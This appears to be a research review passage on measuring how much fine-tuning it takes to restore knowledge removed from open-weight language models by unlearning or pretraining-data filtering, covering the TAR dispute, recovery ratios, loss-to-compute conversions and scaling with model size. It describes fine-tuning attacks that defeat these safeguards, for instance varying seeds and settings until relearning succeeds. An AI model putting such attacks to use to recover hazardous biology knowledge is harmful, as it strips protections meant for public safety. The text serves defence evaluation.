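The compute for each run can be estimated from the number of tokens it processes. Deeb and Roger's attack went through 628 facts six times, or 3,768 questions. If a question with its options takes up 100 tokens, which is only a guess, one run processes about 377,000 tokens. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a run on an 8-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 8 billion × 377,000, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Runs at all six learning rates take about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in total.

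Many attackers instead freeze the model's weights and train a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA. They still pass the error back through the layers, but they skip most of the work of computing weight updates, so the factor of 6 falls to about 4.

The cost of the whole search applies to the first attacker, who has to find training settings that work. Later attackers can copy those settings because every downloaded copy of an open-weight model is identical, so only the cost of the winning run applies to them. The cost of the winning run is therefore the better numerator for the recovery ratio, with the search cost reported next to it. The never-exposed model needs an equally thorough search, or the ratio will partly measure differences in tuning.

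Against some defences, the same attack works with one random ordering of the data and fails with another. If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying until one works will spend c/p on average, or five times the cost of a single run when p = 0.2. The recovery cost should therefore include failed runs, at least until somebody publishes an ordering that works.

### The dispute over TAR

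*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a prominent defence that ran into this problem. The developer first scrambles the model's activations on dangerous text, much as in RMU. Then, over 750 further rounds, the developer simulates short fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps and adjusts the starting weights so that these attacks leave the model as uncertain as before.

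Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a Llama 3 model against 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of them lasting 1,000 steps and some of them lasting 5,000. After an attack, accuracy on the biology questions averaged 31.3% for TAR, compared with 57.7% for RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.9%. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but acknowledged that TAR did not resist the two attacks that trained only a small set of added weights.

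An average can hide such failures. Suppose those two attacks had each brought the model to 65%. The overall average would still be 31.3% if the other 26 averaged 28.7%. A real attacker would use one of the two attacks that work, so a measure of recovery cost should take the minimum over the attacks, not the average. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) make the same objection in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset, so the average also depended on how many variants of each attack the researchers included.

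Qi and colleagues then used the original code to run three of the original attacks five times each, varying only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training such as the order of the data. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had reached about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The original scores fell within the range of the repeats, so they were accurate, but they came from unlucky runs. If an attack works 30% of the time, a single trial will fail 70% of the time, but five trials will all fail only 17% of the time.

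Modest changes to the training settings made the attack succeed consistently. TAR appears to have worked mainly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, and more careful training avoided the instability. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone, which should contain none of the dangerous knowledge, also largely restored the biology score, which is strong evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

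For an earlier release of the model, even the starting score was misleading. That release scored about 25% on the standard form of the questions, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put them in Llama 3's usual chat format and took the answers from its free-form replies. A later release fixed this, but it often answered harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is, with gibberish.

The successful repeats used 1,000 steps, so TAR's recovery cost is at most 1,000 steps. The original failed attacks had suggested a higher cost, above 1,000 steps for most and above 5,000 for the longest. These figures are compatible because a failed attack sets a lower limit only for that method. Qi and colleagues allow that defences like TAR may still raise the cost of some attacks. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because some attacks processed 32 texts per step and others 64.

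### Starting from the same score

Most unlearning methods have an adjustable strength, which also makes it hard to compare two defences. Unlearning more aggressively usually lowers the score before the attack, so the attacker has more of the score to regain. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* found that missing names and titles became harder to recover as unlearning went on. Comparing a strong setting of one method with a weak setting of another may therefore measure the difference between the settings instead of the methods.

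The gain from relearning can mislead in the opposite direction. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes minor component unlearning, which concentrates the changes on the directions along which activations vary least. On computer security questions, a combination of two older methods started at 20.2% and rose to 37.2% after the attack, a gain of 17.0 points. With the new technique added, the model started at 25.9% and rose to 31.6%, a gain of 5.7 points. About half of the 11.3-point difference between these gains comes from the higher starting score, and the rest from the lower final score. The 20.2% starting score is also below chance, so the first few points of improvement could occur without any knowledge of computer security.

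It is fairer to compare models that start from nearly the same score, and the paper has several such pairs. On the computer security questions, RMU rose from 28.7% to 54.6% alone and from 28.8% to 53.9% with the new technique added, so the technique barely helped. On biology, the combined older methods rose from 22.1% to 29.7% alone and from 22.8% to 26.4% with the new technique. The advantage here is larger, but sampling error could account for a difference of three points if the test sets are about as small as Deeb and Roger's.

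Two models with equal starting scores can still hold very different amounts of hidden knowledge, and the attack is supposed to reveal that difference. If the starting scores differ, for example 40% for the unlearned model and 25% for the never-exposed model, a low recovery ratio may partly reflect unlearning that was too weak, so the researcher should report both scores.

### Runs that end before the target

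Some attacks use up their budget without reaching the target, so the researcher knows only that they would need more than that budget to succeed. Statisticians call such a result censored. Survival times are censored in the same way when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive.

The best-known example is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues attacked models pretrained on filtered data by fine-tuning them on the WMDP biology papers for two passes, or 305 million tokens. They describe the models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps, more than in any of the ten earlier studies they compared, and report a more than tenfold advantage over defences added after pretraining. The figure of 10,000 is presumably rounded, since each step had room for 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 tokens and 305 million tokens would fill about 9,300 steps. If the recovery target is the unfiltered model's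 score, and resistance means that the filtered models stayed below it, this attack would need more than 305 million tokens to succeed.

The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.055% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. The filter flagged 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining, which covered 500 billion tokens, and 9.36% in a final phase of 50 billion tokens of selected data. If flagged documents were of average length, they held about 47 billion tokens, and the attack used the equivalent of 0.65% of them. Much of the flagged text was harmless biology, so the amount that matters is smaller, but nobody knows by how much. If it was a tenth, and if recovery required two-thirds of it, as it did for the strictly filtered model in the SGTM experiment, an attacker would need around three billion tokens. This rough guess suggests that the attack budget could have been ten times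 too small to observe recovery at all.

A censored result is also a lower bound only for the attack that produced it. The TAR dispute shows that a better attack can succeed within such a limit. O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate and four runs, two updating every weight and two using LoRA. Their graphs show the average of the four, although an attacker would care about the best. Other evidence supports their conclusion, especially the finding that fine-tuning on ordinary text recovered nothing, but they didn't search the settings as thoroughly as Deeb and Roger did.

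The filtered models approximate never-exposed models, so their 305 million tokens belong in the denominator of the recovery ratio. If an unlearned version of the same model reached the target after 10 million tokens, the ratio would be below 10/305, or 0.033, at least for this way of training. If the unlearned model had still not reached the target at 305 million tokens, and the never-exposed model had reached it at 200 million, the ratio would be above 1.5. If neither model reaches the target before its run ends, the ratio could be anything. Treating the budget limit as the number of tokens needed would then give a ratio of exactly 1, making a lack of data look like perfect unlearning.

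### What to report

Underwriters Laboratories, an American certification company, gives a safe a TL-15 rating if it withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Qi and colleagues mention this rating as a model for claims about AI safeguards because it specifies the attacker's tools and time. A reported recovery cost needs the same kind of detail.

The report should name the test and the recovery target, and give the scores of the original and unlearned models before the attack. It should describe the attack data and say whether they contain the answers. It should list the settings tried, the number of random seeds for each, and how many runs succeeded. It should give the amount of training in the successful run that needed the least, separately from the amount used in the search. Tokens and FLOP are the most useful units, and the number of weights the attacker updated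 is also useful. If the report gives only a step count, it should also give the number of tokens per step. If no run succeeded, it should give the largest budget tried, marked as a limit.

For *Deep Ignorance*, such an entry might describe an attack that trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with filtered pretraining data on WMDP biology papers, in four runs at one learning rate. The target was the unfiltered model's score on 868 biology questions, and no run reached it within 305 million tokens, or at most 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. This is less impressive than "resistant to 10,000 steps", but another researcher could use it to choose the next attack.

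## Estimating the cost of learning from scratch

Researchers can measure the denominator of the recovery ratio by training a never-exposed model and attacking it, but that takes about as much compute as training the original model. A method that needs less compute uses the loss curves of ordinary models to convert a loss into an amount of compute. Many of the most striking figures about filtering come from this conversion, although it doesn't measure how much training a model needs to relearn a capability.

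### Training a reference model

Lee and colleagues trained a never-exposed model for each experiment, then fine-tuned it on the forget set for 500 steps, using the same range of learning rates as for the unlearned models. They could filter the training data perfectly because they had assembled it themselves. The Korean text came from its own collection. In a second experiment, on arithmetic, they sought to remove multiplication and division, and all of those problems came from a synthetic dataset.

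The two experiments handled the gap in the training data differently. The model that never saw Korean trained on one billion tokens of English, half as much text as the original model. The model that never saw multiplication got extra English text in place of the missing problems, so it trained for as many steps as the original. Either choice is defensible, but they produce different reference models. Shilov and colleagues also kept the number of steps fixed, and their filtered models had better general knowledge than the original. A model with more general training may learn biology faster, which would lower the baseline cost of learning it from scratch.

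Such experiments are practical with small models, which take little compute to train. If training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, the English-only model took about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* took nearly 40,000 times as much. A reference run for a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten million times as much as the English-only model. The developer would need another run for each further capability, because a model trained without virology data can't serve as a reference for computer security.

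A reference run also needs labels for all of the pretraining data, whereas the unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tested needed them for less than 0.01% of it.

A developer can't get a never-exposed model more cheaply by taking a half-trained copy of the original and filtering only the remaining data, because the copy has already learned much of the subject. When Rathi and Radford tested late filtering on models with up to 521 million parameters, starting 40% of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective.

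### Text that gets past the filter

In real web text, the unwanted subject is spread thinly across many documents. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove and trained classifiers to find it in a large collection of educational web pages. About 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The classifier that judged whole documents flagged 18%. Even if every flagged document were in that 37%, at least 19% of the collection would pass the filter despite being more than a tenth medical. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing a subject during pretraining, also notes that documents the classifier misses stay in the ordinary training data.

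Filtering individual tokens helps, but Rathi and Radford's best token classifier still had an error rate of 11% against the labels they treated as correct. They also flipped labels at random to test the effect of such errors. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective when the error rate was low, but further errors changed little once the rate was high. Even a few errors therefore make a reference model much less useful.

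Contamination of this kind makes unlearning look better than it is. Suppose an unexposed model needs 100 million tokens to reach the target, a contaminated reference needs 60 million and the unlearned model needs 30 million. The recovery ratio should be 0.3, but the contaminated reference gives 0.5. Filtering out neighbouring sciences too can make unlearning look worse than it is.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering makes the weights independent of the excluded data, in the sense that the mutual information between them is zero. But the remaining safe data can still teach the model things that help with the harmful task. Someone who has studied ordinary biochemistry has a head start in toxicology, and the same presumably holds for a model. The baseline should include this head start, because unlearning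 isn't supposed to remove ordinary biochemistry.

### Starting from random weights

Some researchers would rather compare the unlearned model with a network that has random weights. This avoids filtering and a second pretraining run, but it measures something different. Lee and colleagues' arithmetic data included word problems. Their never-exposed model could already read English and add, so it only had to learn to multiply and divide. A random network would also have to learn to read, and most of its training would go into skills that unlearning never touched.

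The baseline cost is therefore much higher when training starts from random weights, and the ratio is much lower. A developer could also get a misleadingly high ratio by damaging the model so badly that it has to relearn English along with biology. Its recovery cost would be close to the cost of training a random network, so the ratio would approach 1 even though the method had ruined the model. If the baseline were instead a competent model that had never been exposed to biology, the ratio would be far above 1, which would at least show that something other than the loss of biology was slowing the damaged model down.

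A random network may be unusable as a baseline when the attack dataset is small. It could memorise the few million tokens it trains on without ever learning enough language to reach the target on new text, which would make the baseline cost for that dataset infinite.

### Is there only one retrained model?

The baseline so far depends on each model having a single never-exposed counterpart. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that matching this counterpart is an ill-posed goal for a large class of unlearning methods. They count an unlearned model as equivalent to the retrained one if the average squared distance between the two models' predictions is at most a small number ε.

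Their theorem concerns two models that train on the same two datasets in opposite orders. The final weights differ, because later training partly overwrites earlier training. Both models then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights beforehand, the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀,

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the step size and the inputs in the forget set. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that lies along those inputs. If it grows by a tenth per step, it will be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The models' predictions move apart exponentially, and eventually the two can't both be within ε of the same retrained model.

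The proof applies to linear regression with more parameters than data points, where each training stage also penalises movement away from the previous weights. It covers only "local" unlearning, which uses gradients from the forget set alone. Gradient difference and RMU also train on a retain set, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also takes the retrained model as the given target. It shows that the same local procedure can't bring both of two models with different histories to this target, but leaves open whether the target is well defined.

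Yu and colleagues then ran experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, on instructions, invented authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They put the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other three stages in the same order. They made each model unlearn the refusals with one of three local methods. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning had the least effect when the refusals had come last. With gradient ascent on the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last.

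This experiment has a natural retrained model. Without the refusals, all four versions go through the same three stages in the same order, so they share a single retrained counterpart. The divergence therefore comes from the unlearning and is little evidence against using a retrained model as a baseline.

The argument's premise is a bigger problem for the denominator than the theorem is. If the order of training affects the final model, then models that have never seen the forget data can also differ from one another, and they may differ in how fast they learn it. *Removing Information Content* reports a related result, in which changing some of the attention weights in a single pass, with no training, made one model slower to fine-tune without altering its outputs. Two models can therefore have different relearning costs even if their predictions are identical, which would make them perfectly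 equivalent under the definition of Yu and colleagues.

The baseline cost therefore depends on the training recipe. The reference model should go through the same training stages as the original, in the same order and with the same settings, and evaluators should report what replaced the missing text. Training several reference models with different random seeds would show how much the cost varies. If they reach the target after 80 to 100 million tokens and the unlearned model reaches it after 20 million, the ratio is between 0.20 and 0.25, so the variation between runs hardly matters.

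### Turning loss into compute

Developers who can't afford a reference run often know how the loss of ordinary models falls as training compute rises. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that this relationship follows a power law, as *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) recounts. In its simplest form,

loss = a × C^(−b),

where C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of models of different sizes. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −b. Solving for C gives

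C = (a / loss)^(1/b).

To use the formula, researchers fit the curve to ordinary models' losses on the forget domain, such as medical text. They then insert the loss of the filtered or unlearned model. The result is its loss-matched compute, the training compute at which an ordinary model would predict medical text equally badly. If the treated model actually used more compute than this, the slowdown is

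slowdown = actual compute / loss-matched compute = (treated loss / ordinary loss)^(1/b),

where the ordinary loss is that of an unfiltered model trained with the same compute as the treated one.

The conversion is useful because equal differences in loss can correspond to very unequal amounts of training. Shilov and colleagues point out that reducing the loss from 10 to 9 takes far less compute than reducing it from 3 to 2. With b = 0.05, the first reduction requires multiplying compute by about 8 and the second by about 3,300.

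The exponent b is small, so 1/b is large, and modest differences in loss turn into enormous differences in compute. With b = 0.05, a loss 20% above the ordinary one means a slowdown of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. With b = 0.06, the power is 16.7 and the slowdown is only about 21. The gap between the two exponents matters more as the loss rises:

| Treated loss compared with ordinary loss | Slowdown if b = 0.05 | Slowdown if b = 0.06 |
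|---|---|---|
| 5% higher | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 20% higher | 38 | 21 |
| 50% higher | 3,300 | 860 |

An increase of 0.01 in the fitted exponent therefore nearly halves a 38-fold slowdown and cuts a 3,300-fold one by almost three-quarters. Errors in measuring the loss also affect the estimate. With b = 0.05, a 1% error in the treated model's loss changes the estimated slowdown by about 22%.

The shape of the curve adds further uncertainty. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss can't fall to zero, and many researchers add a constant floor to the formula. Suppose the ordinary loss is 2.5, the treated loss is 3.0 and the floor is 1.5. The simple curve with b = 0.05 gives a slowdown of about 38, while a curve with this floor and the same slope at 2.5 gives about 26. Both curves could fit a handful of ordinary models quite well.

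### Slowdowns of 30 and 7,000

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text with the medical content filtered out. The document filter dropped whole pages, while token removal replaced each medical token with a placeholder and never trained the model to predict the original token. They measured the loss on research articles from PubMed, a database of medical papers, after removing non-medical passages and tokens.

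For the largest models, the slowdown was around 30 times for document filtering and more than 7,000 times for token removal. These published slowdowns are the inverse of the formula in the paper's appendix, which divides the loss-matched compute by the actual compute and would give about 1/7,000 for token removal. Rathi and Radford joined neighbouring points for the ordinary models with straight lines on the logarithmic graph, rather than fitting one curve to all of them.

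These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased training tokens in proportion to parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 means the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an ordinary model with about 22 million parameters.

In the range that Rathi and Radford give for their pretraining experiments, the largest model used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest, so a slowdown of more than 890 lies beyond the measured curve. To get 7,000, they presumably extended the line to an eighth of the smallest model's compute. The figure of 30 is well within the range, but 7,000 depends on the line staying straight. If the exponent were 10% higher or lower with the same losses, 7,000 would become about 3,100 or 19,000, while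 30 would become only about 22 or 44.

Token removal clearly left the model far worse at predicting medical text than document filtering did, but this doesn't show how much less the model can do. Both filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, although their slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200. The difference was clearer on open-ended questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model at least mentioned contaminated food, while the model with token removal described botulism as the formation of a larger cell in the body.

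### The penalty and leakage of SGTM

Shilov and colleagues used the same conversion to judge SGTM, their method of confining a subject to weights that they later delete. They fitted curves to four ordinary models with 34 to 254 million parameters, giving each 20 training tokens per parameter. For the largest, that comes to 5.08 billion tokens, which explains why its training settings imply more text than the 3.7 billion tokens in the dataset. There was a separate curve for each type of text, and they expressed the results as a compute penalty, the percentage by which the loss-matched compute falls short of the compute of the ordinary 254-million-parameter model:

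| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filtering | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filtering | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% or 6% |

The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else. The negative figures mean that the filtered models were better at general knowledge than the ordinary model, because they used the freed training steps for general text. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge is 5% in the main results and 6% in the introduction, and the appendix gives both. The discrepancy is small enough to come from rounding. If b were 0.05 for general text, penalties of 5% and 6% would mean losses only 0.26% and 0.31% above the ordinary model's.

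Penalties near 100% are hard to interpret because a small change in the penalty means a large change in the slowdown. A 95% penalty is a 20-fold slowdown, and a 99% penalty is a 100-fold slowdown. Because of rounding alone, a reported 99% could mean anything from a 67-fold to a 200-fold slowdown. SGTM's result on biology is also just outside the measured range, since its loss-matched compute is about 1% of the largest ordinary model's compute and the smallest ordinary model used 1.8%.

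A second measure from the same paper, called leakage, converts the loss into tokens of the unwanted subject. It shows how much the model learned from examples that the labels had missed. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English in a collection of children's stories, adding a little more Spanish each time, and recorded the loss on Spanish. This gave them a curve from Spanish tokens to loss. They then took an SGTM model with 64 million parameters that had trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, a fifth of all the Spanish. Its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of the two:

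965,000 / 144 million ≈ 0.007.

A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. For this SGTM model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

Leakage has an advantage over loss-matched compute as a measure of lost knowledge, because it isolates the Spanish. All the models on the curve learned the same English, whereas an ordinary model with less compute is worse at everything. But the leakage figures may somewhat overstate how much Spanish was removed. Deleting weights can leave some words with extremely low probabilities, which inflates the loss and would make the model look as if it had learned from fewer Spanish tokens than it had. In the other experiments, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by retraining one adjustment per vocabulary item after the deletion. They left out the correction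 when they measured leakage, to make models of different sizes easier to compare.

### Why a high loss is not a high recovery cost

Loss-matched compute measures how little knowledge the model has now, or at least how little appears in its outputs, rather than how much training would restore the lost knowledge.

SGTM's model had the same biology loss as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute. An attacker would not have to redo the other 99% of the training, because fine-tuning restored the original biology loss with about 184 million tokens, counting the general text in the mixture, which is less than 4% of the 5.08 billion in the original run. The ordinary model is bad at biology partly because it is bad at English, whereas SGTM's model had good English and was missing only biology. Converting loss to compute also exaggerates the differences between methods. The resulting slowdown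 for SGTM is about five times that for weak filtering, but SGTM needed only 8% more biology tokens to recover.

For a model with suppressed knowledge, the conversion can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Rathi and Radford applied RMU to their largest ordinary model, and its medical loss rose to about three times that of the model with token removal. With b = 0.05, tripling the loss multiplies the estimated slowdown by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. But RMU had disrupted the model's predictions without removing much of the underlying knowledge, and the model recovered faster under fine-tuning than any of the filtered ones.

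Two models with nearly identical outputs can need very different amounts of training to recover a capability. Lee and colleagues trained an original model to imitate a never-exposed one until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable on both the forget set and the retain set. Their loss-matched compute should have been almost the same, but the imitator relearned the forgotten capability much faster than the never-exposed model learned it.

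An inverted scaling curve can still supply a denominator for the comparison. With the loss set to the recovery target, the curve gives the compute an ordinary model needs to reach that target from random weights on the usual training mixture, including the compute spent learning English. To estimate the compute a competent model needs to learn one missing subject, it would be better to train models at several small sizes without any exposure to that subject, run the recovery attack on each, and fit a curve to the compute used. Extending that curve to a large model would still be a guess, but it would at least exclude the compute needed to learn everything else.

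## How the ratio changes with model size

Researchers usually have to measure the recovery ratio on small models, because training a second large model that has never seen the removed subject costs too much. The result may not carry over to large models, since the amount of training needed to recover a capability and the amount needed to learn it from scratch can both change with size. A larger model may need less training to uncover hidden knowledge, but it may also learn an unfamiliar subject from less text. The ratio falls with size only if the training needed for recovery shrinks by a larger factor than the training needed to learn from scratch.

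### The attack on the filtered medical models

The main evidence comes from the medical models of Rathi and Radford, which have 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At each size they attacked three filtered models and a model unlearned with RMU. The filtered models were trained with document filtering, token removal or loss masking. Loss masking lets the model read medical tokens but never trains it to predict them.

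Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 with two strengths of weight decay, and kept the settings that reached this point in the fewest steps. At two of the six sizes, the best learning rate was the highest one they tried, so a higher rate might have needed fewer steps.

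The compute needed to recover or learn the capability, as a share of each model's pretraining compute, fell as the models grew. It fell fastest for RMU, so the recovery ratio fell too. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than the document-filtered model, 3 times fewer than the model with loss masking and 13 times fewer than the model with token removal. RMU's recovery ratio is therefore about 0.67, 0.33 or 0.08, depending on which filtered model is the baseline. The lowest figure is probably the fairest, since document filtering lets a good deal of medical text through and loss masking still shows the model that text.

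Some of that decline may come from the set-up. Rathi and Radford used the same RMU settings at every size, and settings that suit a small model may be too weak for a large one. Also, each step of the attack processed about 41,000 tokens, and the RMU model's loss dropped steeply within the first couple of steps. If recovery takes only a few steps, a 1.5-fold gap could be the difference between two steps and three.

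### How 13 and 7,000 fit together

Token removal gave the largest model a 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, yet attacking that model took only 13 times as many tokens as attacking the RMU model. These figures can both be right because the first compares the filtered model, before any attack, with ordinary models trained from random weights, while the second compares attacks on two models that had already learned English and much else.

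The slowdown therefore includes training in grammar and general knowledge, which the filtered model doesn't need. It can quickly learn the medical terms and facts it lacks from journal articles because it can already understand the rest of the text. *DETER* reports that, in a similar attack, a billion-parameter model with token-level filtering caught up after 230,000 tokens, about 0.001% of the number it had processed in pretraining.

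The RMU model recovered first despite a starting loss of 10.73, close to the 11.5 it would have had by giving equal probability to all of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The two measures rank the filters in the same order, but the slowdowns for document filtering and token removal differ by a factor of about 230, while the amounts of training needed for the attack differ by a factor of about 9.

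### When a falling share is not a cheaper attack

The compute needed for recovery, as a share of pretraining compute, can fall with model size even if the attack uses the same amount of text. Rathi and Radford pretrained larger models on proportionally more text, so their largest model was trained on about 30 times as many tokens as their smallest. If both recovered after the same number of tokens, the largest model's share would be a thirtieth of the smallest's.

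The token counts in *DETER* suggest that this explains much of the trend. The paper's own method, suppression, pretrains on filtered text and takes a step of gradient ascent on medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps. The table shows how many tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed. The shares in brackets assume 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, roughly what the researchers used.

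| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million (0.0058%) | 0.16 million (0.0071%) | 0.39 million (0.017%) |
| 224 million | 0.12 million (0.0027%) | 0.18 million (0.0040%) | 0.47 million (0.010%) |
| 521 million | 0.12 million (0.0012%) | 0.18 million (0.0017%) | 1.58 million (0.015%) |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million (0.0005%) | 0.23 million (0.0011%) | 2.09 million (0.010%) |

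For document filtering, the share fell by a factor of about 12 from the smallest model to the largest, but the number of tokens hardly changed. The attack on the largest model took seven times as many FLOP as the attack on the smallest, because larger models use more compute per token. For suppression, the share shows no steady trend, and the number of tokens rose fivefold. Undoing suppression took 3 times as much compute as undoing document filtering on the smallest model and 20 times as much on the largest.

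*DETER* also tested RMU, but on models trained on filtered data. At every model size, RMU added only 40,000 to 50,000 tokens to the attack, which then needed 1.34 to 1.47 times as many tokens as it did against filtering alone. The decline that Rathi and Radford saw may therefore depend on the model having hidden medical knowledge to recover, which the filtered models largely lacked.

All of these attacks are too short to teach a model medicine, since 100,000 tokens is only about the length of a novel. These models had trained on educational web pages, so much of the improvement probably came from adapting to the style of journal articles. If so, an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed is a fairly easy target to match. The same concern applies to Rathi and Radford's experiment, which used the same kinds of text.

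Protein models showed the opposite trend. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They left viral proteins out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Every model was pretrained on about 315 billion tokens, so the share could change only if fine-tuning needed more or less data. Recovery took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOP (10¹⁸ FLOP) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion.

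Maiwald and colleagues conclude that larger models need a larger share. The larger models learned faster per step, but filtering had left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and this wider gap mattered more. Their figures support the conclusion well between 150 and 650 million parameters, where the compute needed rose at least ninefold while the model grew about fourfold. The evidence is weaker between 650 million and 3 billion. Each token takes 4.1 times as much compute in the larger model, so an attack with the same number of tokens would take 17 to 19 exaFLOP, which is well within the measured range.

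With a fixed pretraining budget, the share would also have been nearly flat for the document-filtered models in *DETER*, so the disagreement with Rathi and Radford is smaller than it looks.

### The scaling law for transfer

Work on transfer, the benefit a model gets from earlier training on something else, helps explain why the trend can go either way. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models only on code in the programming language Python, and others on English text first and then on Python. They asked how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the English. This amount, the effective data transferred, follows the formula

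D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For the step from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. In one of their examples, a model with 40 million parameters learned from 300,000 characters of Python, and its English training was worth about 1,000 times as much Python again.

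Solving for the fine-tuning data gives

D_F = (D_T / (k × N^β))^(1/α).

If the target D_T is fixed, the fine-tuning data needed for the attack shrink as N^(−β/α), or about N^(−2.1). A model ten times as large then needs about 1/130 as much fine-tuning text. If it also had ten times as much pretraining text, the ratio of fine-tuning text to pretraining text would fall by a factor of about 1,300.

The largest document-filtered model in *DETER* is nine times the size of the smallest, so the formula predicts that it should need about 100 times less fine-tuning text. The actual reduction was only 1.3 times. Medicine may have different constants from Python, but the target also became harder to reach as model size increased, because each attacked model had to match an unfiltered model of its own size, and larger unfiltered models predict medical text better. Under the formula, the amount of fine-tuning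 data stays constant if the required D_T grows as N^0.38, and increases if D_T grows faster.

The law therefore predicts that the share falls for a fixed level of ability, but not necessarily for parity with an unfiltered model. An attacker who wants a certain level of help with virology has no reason to care about parity. Tests that use parity as the target may understate how much easier it is to bring larger models to that level.

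Hernandez and colleagues fitted the formula only to small amounts of fine-tuning data, all of it Python. Because α is small, a 10% error in D_T changes the predicted D_F by about 70%. They also found that small models with plenty of Python data did worse if they had trained on English first, as if the earlier training had made their weights harder to adapt. For the same reason, a missing subject could seem harder to learn in a small model than it really is.

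Later tests give little reason to expect the same constants elsewhere. For *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on five datasets, starting from 15 points in its pretraining. He estimated a "transfer gap" for each dataset, the part of the difficulty that would remain after unlimited general pretraining. It ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for an encyclopedia of a fictional world. By his fitted exponents, halving the part of the loss that training can reduce takes about 21 times as much fine-tuning data for the genome of a house cat, and more than 100,000 times as much for the mathematics papers. Barnett didn't have the budget for enough runs to include model size, and he warns against extending the results to frontier models.

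For image models, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that performance on new tasks depended most on the amount of pretraining data, then on model size, and only modestly on the amount of fine-tuning data. If language models behave similarly, experiments that vary model size but keep the number of tokens per parameter fixed will miss part of the difference between small and frontier models.

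### From small models to frontier ones

The largest model in Rathi and Radford's experiment took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 16,000 times as much, far outside the experiment's 890-fold range. It would also have over 200 tokens per parameter instead of the experiment's 20, which alone would cut an attack's share of pretraining compute by a factor of ten.

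Some trends may reverse as models grow. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Roland and colleagues found in 2026 that filtering did more damage to larger language models, up to 5 billion parameters. But Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses, and they call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters. Better filters may not be available to prevent this. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but notes that researchers haven't established how to choose what to remove reliably at scale.

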